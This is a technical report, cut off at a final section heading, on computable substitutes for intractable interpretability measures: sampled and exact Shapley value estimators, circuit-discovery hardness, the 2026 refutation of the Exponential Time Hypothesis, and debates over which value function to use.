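# Approximations and proxies for quantities that cannot be computed in AI alignment research

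## What makes a quantity impossible to compute, and what can replace it

The Shapley value, borrowed from game theory, measures how much each feature of an input contributed to a neural network's output. To compute it exactly for a loan application with 50 features, an auditor would have to run the network on every subset of those features. That is about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ runs, which would take 36 years at a million runs a second. In practice, the auditor runs the network on a few thousand subsets and reports an average.

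AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and interpretability research studies the computations inside a trained network. Much of the work in both fields relies on measures defined by a quantity that nobody can compute for a model of practical size. Researchers instead compute something that takes less computation and draw their conclusions from that. Whether the conclusions hold depends on how the two quantities relate, which varies a good deal from one measure to the next.

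Some vocabulary helps. The *ideal quantity* is the quantity that the definition of a measure names, whether or not anyone can compute it. A *substitute* is any computable quantity that researchers use in its place, and an *estimator* is a procedure that computes a substitute from a finite sample or a finite amount of work, such as "draw 5,000 subsets at random and average". Two runs of that procedure give two different answers, so its error has two parts. Write $Q$ for the ideal quantity, $\hat{Q}$ for the estimator's output and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over random draws. Then

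$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}] - Q, \qquad \text{variance} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Q} - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}])^2\big],$$

and the expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. Averaging $m$ independent runs divides the variance by $m$ and leaves the bias where it was. A researcher can see variance by repeating the procedure, but can't see bias without some independent knowledge of $Q$. A thousand runs that agree closely may all be wrong by the same amount.

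A *one-sided bound* is a value known to be at least as large as the ideal quantity, or one known to be no larger than it. For example, the length of any program that prints a certain text is an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that prints it.

### Why the ideal is out of reach

The shortest program that prints a given text is the standard example of a quantity that no algorithm can compute. A search would have to run every shorter program to see what it prints, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones. More searching may turn up a shorter program, but no procedure can confirm for every text that the shortest program found so far is the shortest possible.

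The Shapley value is computable in principle. *Verified SHAP* (2026) defines it as a weighted sum over every subset of the other features. No single term is difficult to compute, but each extra feature doubles the number of terms.

Finding the smallest circuit in a network is a search problem. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour, and a *component* is a part that can be changed by itself, such as a neuron or an attention head. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes that checking every subset soon becomes intractable even for modest networks, and gives a toy network on which a faster search goes wrong. Six components receive two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network combines their outputs by exclusive or (written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1).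 The first component outputs $x_2$, two output $x_1$ each, two output $x_1 \oplus x_2$ each, and the last always outputs 0. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the network's output is always $x_2$. A greedy search tries to remove one component at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the output right. It can remove the component that outputs 0, but after that every single removal makes the output wrong, so the search stops with five components. Five is a correct upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit, but the actual size is one, because the first component alone computes $x_2$.

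Some claims would take infinitely many tests to establish. Causal abstraction, roughly the claim that a simple algorithm describes what happens inside a network, covers every *intervention*, meaning every way of setting an internal value by hand and running the rest of the model from there. Internal values vary continuously, so nobody can try them all. Nobody can test every input either, and Hadad and colleagues measured how much a finite test of inputs can miss. They searched small image-recognition networks for circuits in two ways, either testing each candidate on sampled inputs or using verification software that proves a property over a whole continuous region. Of the circuits that passed the sampled tests, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent, depending on the data set, stayed within the permitted error throughout the region around those inputs. All the circuits found with verification stayed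 within it, and they were not much bigger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they averaged 19.2 components, against 16.5 for the circuits found by sampling. The search with verification took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling.

The amount of computation required can also be the only obstacle. For instance, the effect of a training example on a model is the difference between the model trained with it and the model retrained without it. A laboratory might be able to retrain a large model once, but not once for each of a billion examples.

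Other quantities are undefined, so a faster computer doesn't help. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that integrated information, a proposed measure of consciousness, is undefined for a brain because its formula assumes a system without memory.

### Hard in the worst case

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as $n^2$. The standard example of a problem that seems intractable is satisfiability, or SAT. It is the problem of deciding whether a formula that joins true-or-false variables by AND, OR and NOT can be made true by some assignment of values. A proposed assignment can be checked in polynomial time, but finding one that works may take a very long search. NP is the class of yes-or-no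 problems whose "yes" answers have such a check, and a problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproven.

The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to count the assignments that make the formula true. A *#P-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Counting these assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a correct count shows whether the number is zero.

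Both kinds of hardness arise in precise questions about neural networks. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether changing at most $k$ features of an input would reverse a network's decision. Counting the inputs that a network accepts is #P-hard. These problems are hard because networks can imitate logical formulas. A unit that computes $\max(0, 1 - x)$ acts as NOT, and a unit that computes $\max(0, x_1 + \dots + x_n - (n-1))$ acts as AND, so a question about any formula can be restated as a question about a network.

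The Shapley value inherits the difficulty by a short argument. The values $\varphi_i$ of all the features add up to the network's output on the input in question, $f(x)$, minus its average output. Take a network that answers 0 or 1 on $n$ binary features, with all inputs equally likely. Then

$$\text{number of accepted inputs} = 2^n \Big( f(x) - \sum_i \varphi_i \Big),$$

and anyone with exact Shapley values could count. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this link to prove #P-hardness even for networks with a single hidden layer of binary units.

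These results are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, they rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but they don't show how hard the problem is for a particular network. SAT is the best-known example. According to lecture notes for MIT's *SAT Algorithms* (2020), solvers often handle it very efficiently in practice, though some practical instances still take exponential time. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite speedups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s in solvers for one broad family of NP-hard problems, from better algorithms and hardware together.

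Such solvers have helped with the smallest-circuit problem. Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of components such that every working circuit must contain at least one member of each group. The size of the smallest set that includes a member of every group found so far is then a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. Finding that set is also NP-hard, but modern solvers can often do it. Greedy search supplies an upper bound, and in some of their runs the two bounds were equal, which gives the exact size of the smallest circuit. The argument requires that adding components never breaks a working circuit, which is not true for many common tests of a circuit. The runs used small vision networks, and nobody has shown that the method scales to a large language model.

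In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) still defend worst-case analysis. They argue that researchers know too little about which networks are typical to assume easier cases, and that experiments suggest real cases are at least as hard. The first argument is fair, but the second is weaker because the experiments mostly show existing search methods returning circuits that are inconsistent with each other or with the model, and poor methods would produce that result on easy problems too.

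A quantity that is hard to compute exactly may still be easy to approximate well. Counting the inputs that a network with no hidden layers accepts is #P-hard, but Barceló and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the count. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for networks with hidden layers. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many circuit problems are also intractable to approximate, whether the goal is a circuit within a fixed number of components of the smallest one or within a fixed factor of its size.

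### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until recently, many hardness results rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. In 3-SAT, a version of SAT, the formula is a list of conditions on three variables each. ETH states that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$.

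In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, and which counts the solutions as well as finding out whether there are any. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input, and the proof exists in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. OpenAI's algorithm, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, works for conditions of any fixed length. Apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the formula, its running time is $2^E$, where $E$ is at most a constant multiple of

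$$\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}} \cdot n,$$

and the fraction in front of $n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. A "strong" version of the hypothesis, SETH, falls too, because it implies ETH. By late November, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, could report a simpler refutation.

Lower bounds that assumed ETH or SETH are now unsupported. Fortnow gives the example of finding $k$ mutually connected nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes, where the lower bound implied that the obvious method, which takes time around $n^k$, is essentially the best possible. Such claims may still be true, but they need another argument. The same goes for any claim that computing an exact interpretability measure must take exponential time "unless ETH fails".

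NP-hardness and #P-hardness results would hold even if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) were false, because they are theorems about translating one problem into another and do not assume ETH. An algorithm for 3-SAT could be fast enough to refute ETH and still be far slower than polynomial time. Uncomputability results, such as the proof that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every output, do not depend on any conjecture.

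Exact computation has not become any faster in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory. The algorithm also yields nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, since translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same problem can arise with neural networks. Translating a network into a formula ordinarily adds variables for its internal units, so a running time that is subexponential in the number of variables may still exceed $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of features.

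### Approximations and proxies

When a quantity cannot be computed, it matters how much we know about a substitute's error. Barrett and colleagues object that consciousness researchers call their substitutes "approximations" when the word implies more than they can show. They write that one quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and we can bound the largest possible discrepancy between them. Newton's theory of gravitation approximates a rocket's trajectory in this sense, because physicists can work out how far its prediction will stray from the more accurate one given by Einstein's general relativity. Gross domestic product (GDP) is only a proxy for a country's standard of living. It carries some information about living standards, but no formula connects the two, even in theory.

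Their examples stretch the definition slightly, because they include estimates that converge on the right value with unlimited data, even when nobody can state the error for a given amount of data. Here, a substitute for a well-defined ideal quantity is therefore an *approximation* if someone can bound its error or show that the error vanishes with more computation, and a *proxy* if there is no known bound on its distance from the ideal quantity. A one-sided bound, such as an upper bound, is normally a proxy because the ideal quantity may be far from it. Adding a bound on the other side makes it an approximation, and a good one if the two bounds are close.

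Even an excellent approximation can mislead, because calculation error is only one of three gaps between a number and what its user wanted to know. All three can occur in a brain-recording example from Barrett and colleagues. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one signal helps predict another signal, beyond what the second signal's own past allows. Suppose a neuroscientist computes it between the signals from two scalp electrodes. The result contains numerical error because the recording is finite, and this error shrinks as the recording gets longer, provided the signals' statistics stay constant.

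The neuroscientist may instead use Granger causality, which fits a linear model and leaves out nonlinear effects. A longer recording then brings the result closer to the linear part of the transfer entropy, not to the whole. Barrett and colleagues still class Granger causality as an approximation, which seems generous wherever the nonlinear part could be large. The neuroscientist presumably cared about the flow of information between two regions of the cortex. No precise formula links the electrode signals to that flow, so even the exact transfer entropy could give the wrong answer.

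The loan auditor faces the same three gaps. Sampling 5,000 subsets leaves numerical error. The auditor must also decide what to feed the network in place of the features missing from each subset, and different choices define different quantities. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) compares several of these versions of the Shapley value and finds that some are easier to compute than others in certain settings, so an auditor may be tempted to compute an easy one and report it as a hard one. And if the applicant wanted to know what to change to get the loan, even an exact Shapley value of any version would be the wrong quantity.

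Extra computation reduces only the numerical error. If a method estimates a different quantity from the ideal one, comparing its results with *ground truth* may reveal the difference. Ground truth here means the exact ideal value, in cases small or artificial enough to compute it. Because the ideal is the standard in this comparison, the comparison can't reveal that the ideal itself fails to capture what matters.

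Comparisons between models bring a further trap, which needs no mistake by anyone. Suppose the smallest circuit for some behaviour has 10 components in network A and 8 in network B. A greedy search finds a circuit of 12 components in A and one of 13 in B. Both numbers are correct upper bounds. Yet a researcher who ranks the networks by them will conclude that A has the simpler mechanism, when B does. The bound for A is 2 too high and the bound for B is 5 too high, and that difference of 3 outweighs the true difference of 2:

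$$12 - 13 = (10 - 8) + (2 - 5) = -1.$$

If both bounds had been 5 too high, the ranking would have been correct, with 15 for A and 13 for B, even though the total error would have been larger. A ranking depends on whether the two errors are equal, and upper bounds alone can't show that. Adding a lower bound for A wouldn't settle this comparison either, because a correct one is at most 10 and the upper bound for B is 13. The researcher would have to search further, find a circuit for B with 9 components or fewer, and prove that A has none that small.

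## Shapley values estimated from a sample of feature subsets

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. When researchers use it to explain a neural network, the features of one input usually take the place of the people (training examples can too), and the network's output takes the place of the gain. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. This $v$ is the *value function*. However one fills in the absent features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

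$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The term in brackets is the contribution feature $i$ makes when it joins $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the features join in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average contribution of $i$ over all $n!$ orders.

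Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies the following four axioms. Under *efficiency*, the values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Under *symmetry*, two interchangeable features get equal values. Under *null player*, a feature that never changes $v$ gets a value of zero. Under *linearity*, a feature's value for the sum of two value functions is the sum of its values for each function.

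Suppose a network approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant has a steady income and either a guarantor or a house, or both. One applicant has all three, and the auditor marks a feature as absent by entering "no" for it. If the features are added one at a time, starting with income, the second feature added triggers approval. In every other order, adding income triggers it. Income therefore triggers approval in four of the six orders, and the guarantor and the house in one each, so the exact Shapley values are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for the guarantor and the house.

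### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling draws some orders of the features at random, adds the features one at a time in each order, and averages each feature's contributions. If it draws only the orders (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), adding the guarantor produces the approval once, and adding income produces it once. The estimates are then 1/2 for income, 1/2 for the guarantor and 0 for the house. They still add up to 1, because the contributions in each order add up to 1, so an auditor can't use efficiency to detect the error. Symmetry would reveal it here, because the guarantor and the house are interchangeable and should have equal values, but few real features are interchangeable.

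The estimator is unbiased, and after $m$ orders its standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s contribution across orders. For income, $\sigma_i^2 = 2/9$, so the standard error is about 0.047 after 100 orders. Reducing it tenfold, to about 0.0047, takes 10,000 orders.

In the loan application with 50 features, each order requires 49 new subsets, so 5,000 subsets are enough for about 102 orders. If the output is a probability, every contribution lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error with 102 orders is at most about 0.1. Getting it below 0.01 in the worst case would take about 490,000 subsets, far fewer than the $10^{15}$ that the exact value requires.

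A simple way to improve the estimate is to follow each order with its reverse. In the small example, averaging such a pair gives an estimate for income of 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The variance is 1/18, half that of the average over two independent orders.

### Fitting a simpler function to the sample

Permutation sampling uses each subset for only two features, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. Regression methods use it for all of them. KernelSHAP, part of the widely used SHAP software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, fits an additive formula

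$$g(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} a_i$$

to the values $v(S)$ by weighted least squares, with the condition that $g(N) = v(N)$. The weight on a subset of size $\ell$ is $1/\big(\ell(n-\ell)\binom{n}{\ell}\big)$. With these weights, a fit to every subset returns coefficients $a_i$ that are exactly the Shapley values, however badly the additive formula describes $v$. In the loan example all six intermediate subsets have equal weight, and the sum of squares reduces to a multiple of

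$$a_1^2 + (1-a_1)^2 + 2a_2^2 + 2a_3^2,$$

which is smallest, given that the coefficients add up to 1, at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. KernelSHAP fits the formula to a sample of subsets instead. With only {1}, {2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the answer would be 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

LeverageSHAP fits the same formula but samples subsets by their leverage scores, which measure how strongly one data point can move the result of a regression. In this regression, sampling this way makes every subset size equally likely. KernelSHAP's weights are instead largest for very small and very large subsets. With 50 features, sampling in proportion to those weights draws single features about 13 times as often as subsets of 25. LeverageSHAP also enforces the condition on $g(N)$ exactly, whereas common implementations of KernelSHAP use a huge weight that can cause numerical problems.

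TreeMSR replaces the additive formula with an ensemble of decision trees, which can represent interactions between features. Fast algorithms exist for the exact Shapley values of trees. By linearity,

$$\varphi_i(v) = \varphi_i(h) + \varphi_i(v - h)$$

for any fitted function $h$, so TreeMSR computes the first term exactly and estimates the second from the sample. If the trees fit well, $v-h$ is small and so is the sampling error. An impatient user might leave out the second term, but the trees' Shapley values needn't converge on the network's even with unlimited samples. In this report's terms, the correction turns a proxy into an approximation.

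*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) introduces OddSHAP, the newest of these estimators. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. To see why, take a subset $S$ without feature $i$, and let $T$ be all the features outside $S$ other than $i$. The complement of $S \cup \{i\}$ is $T$, and the complement of $T \cup \{i\}$ is $S$. For an even function, the contribution of $i$ to $T$ is therefore minus its contribution to $S$. Shapley's formula gives these two contributions equal weight, so they cancel.

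This explains why many estimators improve when they evaluate each subset together with its complement, a trick that practitioners had used without a general explanation. OddSHAP takes the idea further:

1. It evaluates a sample of subsets and their complements.
2. It fits decision trees to the results and uses them to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features.
3. It fits a regression with one term for each feature and one for each of those interactions, and computes the Shapley values of the fitted function.

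The trees only select the terms, so a poor tree model doesn't introduce a permanent bias. But with fewer than about ten subsets per feature, OddSHAP returns the uncorrected Shapley values of the trees.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight value functions, with about 100 subsets per feature. The table gives mean squared errors for five of the estimators on four of the value functions. The first two columns are for neural networks that process text and images, and the last two are for tree models that process tabular data. Errors in the first three columns are in units of $10^{-5}$, and the average rank covers all eight value functions.

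| Estimator | Text, 14 features | Images, 16 | Cancer, 30 | Crime, 101 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 11 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Trees, uncorrected | 36 | 4.6 | 42 | 5.3 | 5.00 |
| Trees, corrected | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP has the best average rank, but corrected trees do slightly better on both neural networks. Six of the eight value functions come from tree models, because exact values are easy to compute for them, and this may favor methods whose assumptions suit trees. One competing method assumes that interactions involve at most four features. It beat OddSHAP on the cancer data, but its error was about 35 times OddSHAP's on the text network, where interactions among five or more features are common.

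### Errors that more samples reduce

For a fixed value function, permutation sampling, KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and corrected trees all converge on the exact Shapley values. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that for a broad class of estimators, the leading term of the mean squared error is a variance divided by the number of samples. That variance depends on how the estimator draws subsets and on how far $v$ is from the simpler function that the estimator explicitly or implicitly fits. A better fit lowers the variance but leaves the rate unchanged, so halving the typical error still takes four times the samples. For representative estimators, they prove that the formula is accurate once the number of samples exceeds the number of features by a modest factor, long before it approaches $2^n$. Their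 estimator, EASE, chooses how to draw subsets and which function to fit so that the variance is small, and it had lower errors than earlier estimators for the same number of evaluations.

Sampling more subsets doesn't reduce every error. If the auditor replaces absent features with values from 100 past applicants, more subsets bring the estimate closer to the Shapley value for those 100 people, not for the whole population. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values to any chosen accuracy when $v$ is a sum of products with one factor per feature, as it is for decision trees and some statistical models of survival. It turns the sum over subsets into an integral of a polynomial, which a weighted sum over at most $n/2$ points (rounded up) gives exactly. For a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation.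 However, the accuracy guarantee doesn't cover the error from a finite background sample, and a general neural network doesn't have this product structure.

A single run of an estimator gives a number for each feature but doesn't show how much that number would change on a second run. With permutation sampling, the auditor can calculate the spread of contributions across the orders drawn, but this can be misleading in a small sample. In the two-order example, the house contributed 0 both times, so its estimated standard error is 0 while its actual error is 1/6. After ten random orders, there is still a 16 per cent chance that the house has never contributed. In real networks, rare but large contributions also make the estimated error unreliable.

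Repeating the whole estimate shows its variance but takes more computing time. *Verified SHAP* includes timings for a network that classifies mushrooms from 22 features. At the largest sample that fitted in memory, 100 repetitions took 346 seconds with KernelSHAP and 895 seconds with TreeMSR, while computing the exact values took 25 seconds.

### Exact values by bounding whole groups of subsets

*Verified SHAP*, by David Boetius, Shahaf Bassan and colleagues, presents an algorithm that computes those exact values. The algorithm builds on the kind of verification software that Hadad and colleagues used to search for circuits. The loan example can illustrate how it computes the Shapley value of income.

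The algorithm starts with all the subsets of the other two features in one part: the empty set, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. It then finds a lower and an upper bound on income's contribution that hold for every subset in the part. To do this, it writes a subset as a list of zeros and ones, lets each undecided entry range from 0 to 1, and pushes these ranges through the network layer by layer. Income's contribution is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the others, so if the bounds are as tight as possible, they show only that the Shapley value lies between 0 and 1 at this stage.

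Now split the part in two, according to whether the guarantor is present. Each half carries a known share of the total weight in Shapley's formula. If the definition of a part fixes $s$ features, $r$ of them as present, its share is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}},$$

which is 1/2 for each half. With the guarantor present, income always contributes exactly 1, so this half adds 1/2 and needs no more work. Without the guarantor, the contribution is still somewhere between 0 and 1, and the Shapley value therefore lies between 1/2 and 1. Splitting the second half by whether the house is present gives a part with share 1/6 and contribution 1, and a part with share 1/3 and contribution 0. The bounds meet at $1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3$.

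The algorithm multiplies each part's lower bound by that part's share and sums the results, does the same with the upper bounds, and keeps splitting the parts that add most to the gap between the two sums. The sums are valid bounds on the Shapley value at every step, so a user can stop at any time. In the worst case, every part shrinks to a single subset and the method is no better than enumeration, as expected for a #P-hard problem. It saves time when the feature's contribution is constant or nearly constant over large groups of subsets.

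In one test, the researchers divided a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set into an 8 × 8 grid and treated each square as a feature, which gives $2^{64}$ subsets, more than $10^{19}$. The algorithm found all 64 exact values in 34 seconds because the bounds showed that the network's output was constant across many of the subsets, so it didn't have to evaluate them one by one. Absent squares were black, and much of a digit image is black already, so removing many of the squares probably made no difference. The result is weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform on images where every square matters.

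The test on tabular data averaged over 100 background examples and had a time limit of 600 seconds. The times below are medians, and "within 10%" means each value is known to within 10% of the network's output.

| Data set | Features | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Auto | 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | 37 s | 322 s | not reached |
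| Breast cancer | 30 | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | 269 s | not reached | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

Plain enumeration was faster up to 20 features, taking 9 seconds on German credit, but ran out of memory on anything larger. The algorithm raised the limit for exact values from $2^{20}$ subsets to $2^{25}$, and gave looser bounds for up to $2^{60}$. Bounds within 10 per cent may be of little use with 60 features, since many individual values could be smaller than that. In a separate 400-second run on one sonar example, the margin fell to 1.13 per cent.

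The algorithm never reached tight bounds on three data sets: hepatitis C (28 features), lung cancer (56) and online news (58). The number of features is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, because the algorithm did reach tight bounds on sonar, which has more features than any of these. The width of the first bounds is a better guide, so a user can recognise a hopeless case early. The tabular networks were small, mostly with one to three layers of 64 units or fewer. On the mushroom data, running time grew only in proportion to network size, up to 32,768 hidden units, but most of those networks classified the mushrooms perfectly and had probably learned similar rules.

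The exact values also serve as ground truth for the estimators. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as expected from earlier tests on smaller problems. TreeMSR's results varied widely across data sets, despite its good results on tree models. The comparison did not include OddSHAP.

### What an absent feature means

Every method so far takes the value function as given, and no amount of computation can choose one. Two definitions are common. The *marginal* version fixes the features in $S$ at the values they have in the input $x$ and draws the others from the data without regard to those values. The *conditional* version draws them only from cases that match $x$ on the features in $S$:

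$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $f$ is the network, $X$ is a random input, and $X_{\text{rest}}$ is the part of it outside $S$.

Suppose that a network reads only feature 1 and outputs it unchanged. Feature 1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, feature 2 always equals it, and both are 1 in the input at hand. The marginal and conditional versions both give an expected output of 1/2 when no features are present and 1 whenever feature 1 is present. When only feature 2 is present, the marginal version still draws feature 1 at random, so the expected output stays at 1/2. In the conditional version, feature 2 determines feature 1, so the expected output is 1. The exact Shapley values of features 1 and 2 are therefore 1/2 and 0 in the marginal version, and 1/4 and 1/4 in the conditional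 version.

According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), researchers once treated the marginal version as an easy approximation of the conditional one. Many now defend the marginal version in its own right because it always gives zero to a feature the model never uses. However, it requires running the network on impossible inputs, such as one where feature 1 is 0 and its copy is 1, and training does not constrain the network's output on those inputs. The conditional version avoids them but requires estimating conditional averages, and with 50 features there may be no past applicant who matches the present one on even a moderately large subset.

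Whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values depends on the question. If a lender's network never reads ethnicity but does read a postcode that correlates with it, the marginal value of ethnicity is zero, but the conditional value may not be. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the network uses needs the marginal value, while a regulator who wants to know whether the decisions track ethnicity would learn more from the conditional value.

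A third option replaces the values of absent features with those from a single reference input. In the example with the copied feature, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1 if the reference is (0, 0) and 0 if it is (1, 1). Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when features are independent, and recommend that researchers report the value function and reference along with the scores. This is sensible, but it helps only readers who know what each choice implies.

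### Relevant features with a value of zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to the exact Shapley values themselves. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they point out that hardly anyone had examined whether the exact values are any good, because nearly everyone approximates them. They judge the values against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to some sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. They prove that for some classifiers, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero Shapley value, a relevant one gets zero, or both. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds constructions in which an irrelevant feature has a larger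 absolute value than a relevant one.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a case small enough to check by hand. A model has two binary features. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 3/2 when feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. The input is (1, 1), and all four inputs are equally likely. Fixing feature 1 guarantees the output, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. The value function is 3/4 for the empty set, 1 for {1}, 5/4 for {2} and 1 for both. Hence

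$$\varphi_1 = \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac34\big) + \tfrac12\big(1 - \tfrac54\big) = 0, \qquad \varphi_2 = \tfrac12\big(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\big) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

The marginal and conditional versions give the same values here because the features are independent, so neither helps. Similar examples exist for smooth models with continuous inputs.

The arithmetic is correct, but the standard for calling these values misleading is debatable. Feature 1 gets zero because it raises the expected output when it joins first and lowers it by the same amount when it joins second. Feature 2 makes no difference to the output once feature 1 is known to be 1, but it matters a lot when feature 1 is unknown, and Shapley's formula averages over both situations. Someone who wants to divide the difference between 1 and the average output of 3/4 may accept this result, but anyone who reads a zero as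 "this feature had no influence on the decision" will be wrong. *Null importance* (2026) states that, in general, for a marginal-style value function, a feature whose setting never changes $v$ must get zero, but a zero can also come from contributions that cancel. The examples prove that misleading values exist, but they don't show that such values are common in trained networks.

One reply is that analysts should judge whether a model uses a feature by checking whether its Shapley value varies across inputs, rather than by looking at a single input. *InstaSHAP* (2025) compares a zero Shapley value to a cosine curve crossing zero at one point. The check works in the two-feature model, where the value of feature 1 is 1/2 at the input (1, 0) and −1/2 at (0, 0). It can fail when features are dependent. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs functions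 that depend on a feature whose Shapley value is zero at every input in the data. The problem disappears if the analyst also computes Shapley values for all combinations of the features' individual values, including combinations that never occur together. Even then, the applicant whose income received a value of zero learns nothing about their own case from the check.

The critics propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the use of expected outputs, and instead sets $v(S)$ to 1 if $S$ is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. In the two-feature model, this gives feature 1 a value of 1 and feature 2 a value of 0. In general, a feature now gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proves the same property for scores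 based on the smallest groups of features that can reverse the prediction when they change. However, the new value function discards information about the size of a feature's effect. If a feature moves a classifier's probability of approval from 51 to 99 per cent without changing the decision, that adds nothing to the feature's score.

It also brings back the problem of computation. Proving that a set is sufficient can be very hard for a complex network, so the critics' tool, nuSHAP, often looks for counterexamples only in a sample of inputs. A small sample can make an insufficient set look sufficient, but never the reverse, so the substitute for $v(S)$ is an upper bound. The Shapley value averages differences between these bounds, so it may be too high or too low. nuSHAP then estimates that average by permutation sampling.

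Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's ranking of the top five features with the usual SHAP ranking, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. The average score was 0.84 on a small iris data set, 0.37 on census data and 0.00 on MNIST. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which seems too strong for the iris data. The comparison shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it doesn't show which ranking would be more useful to a user.

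### Predicting what happens if a feature changes

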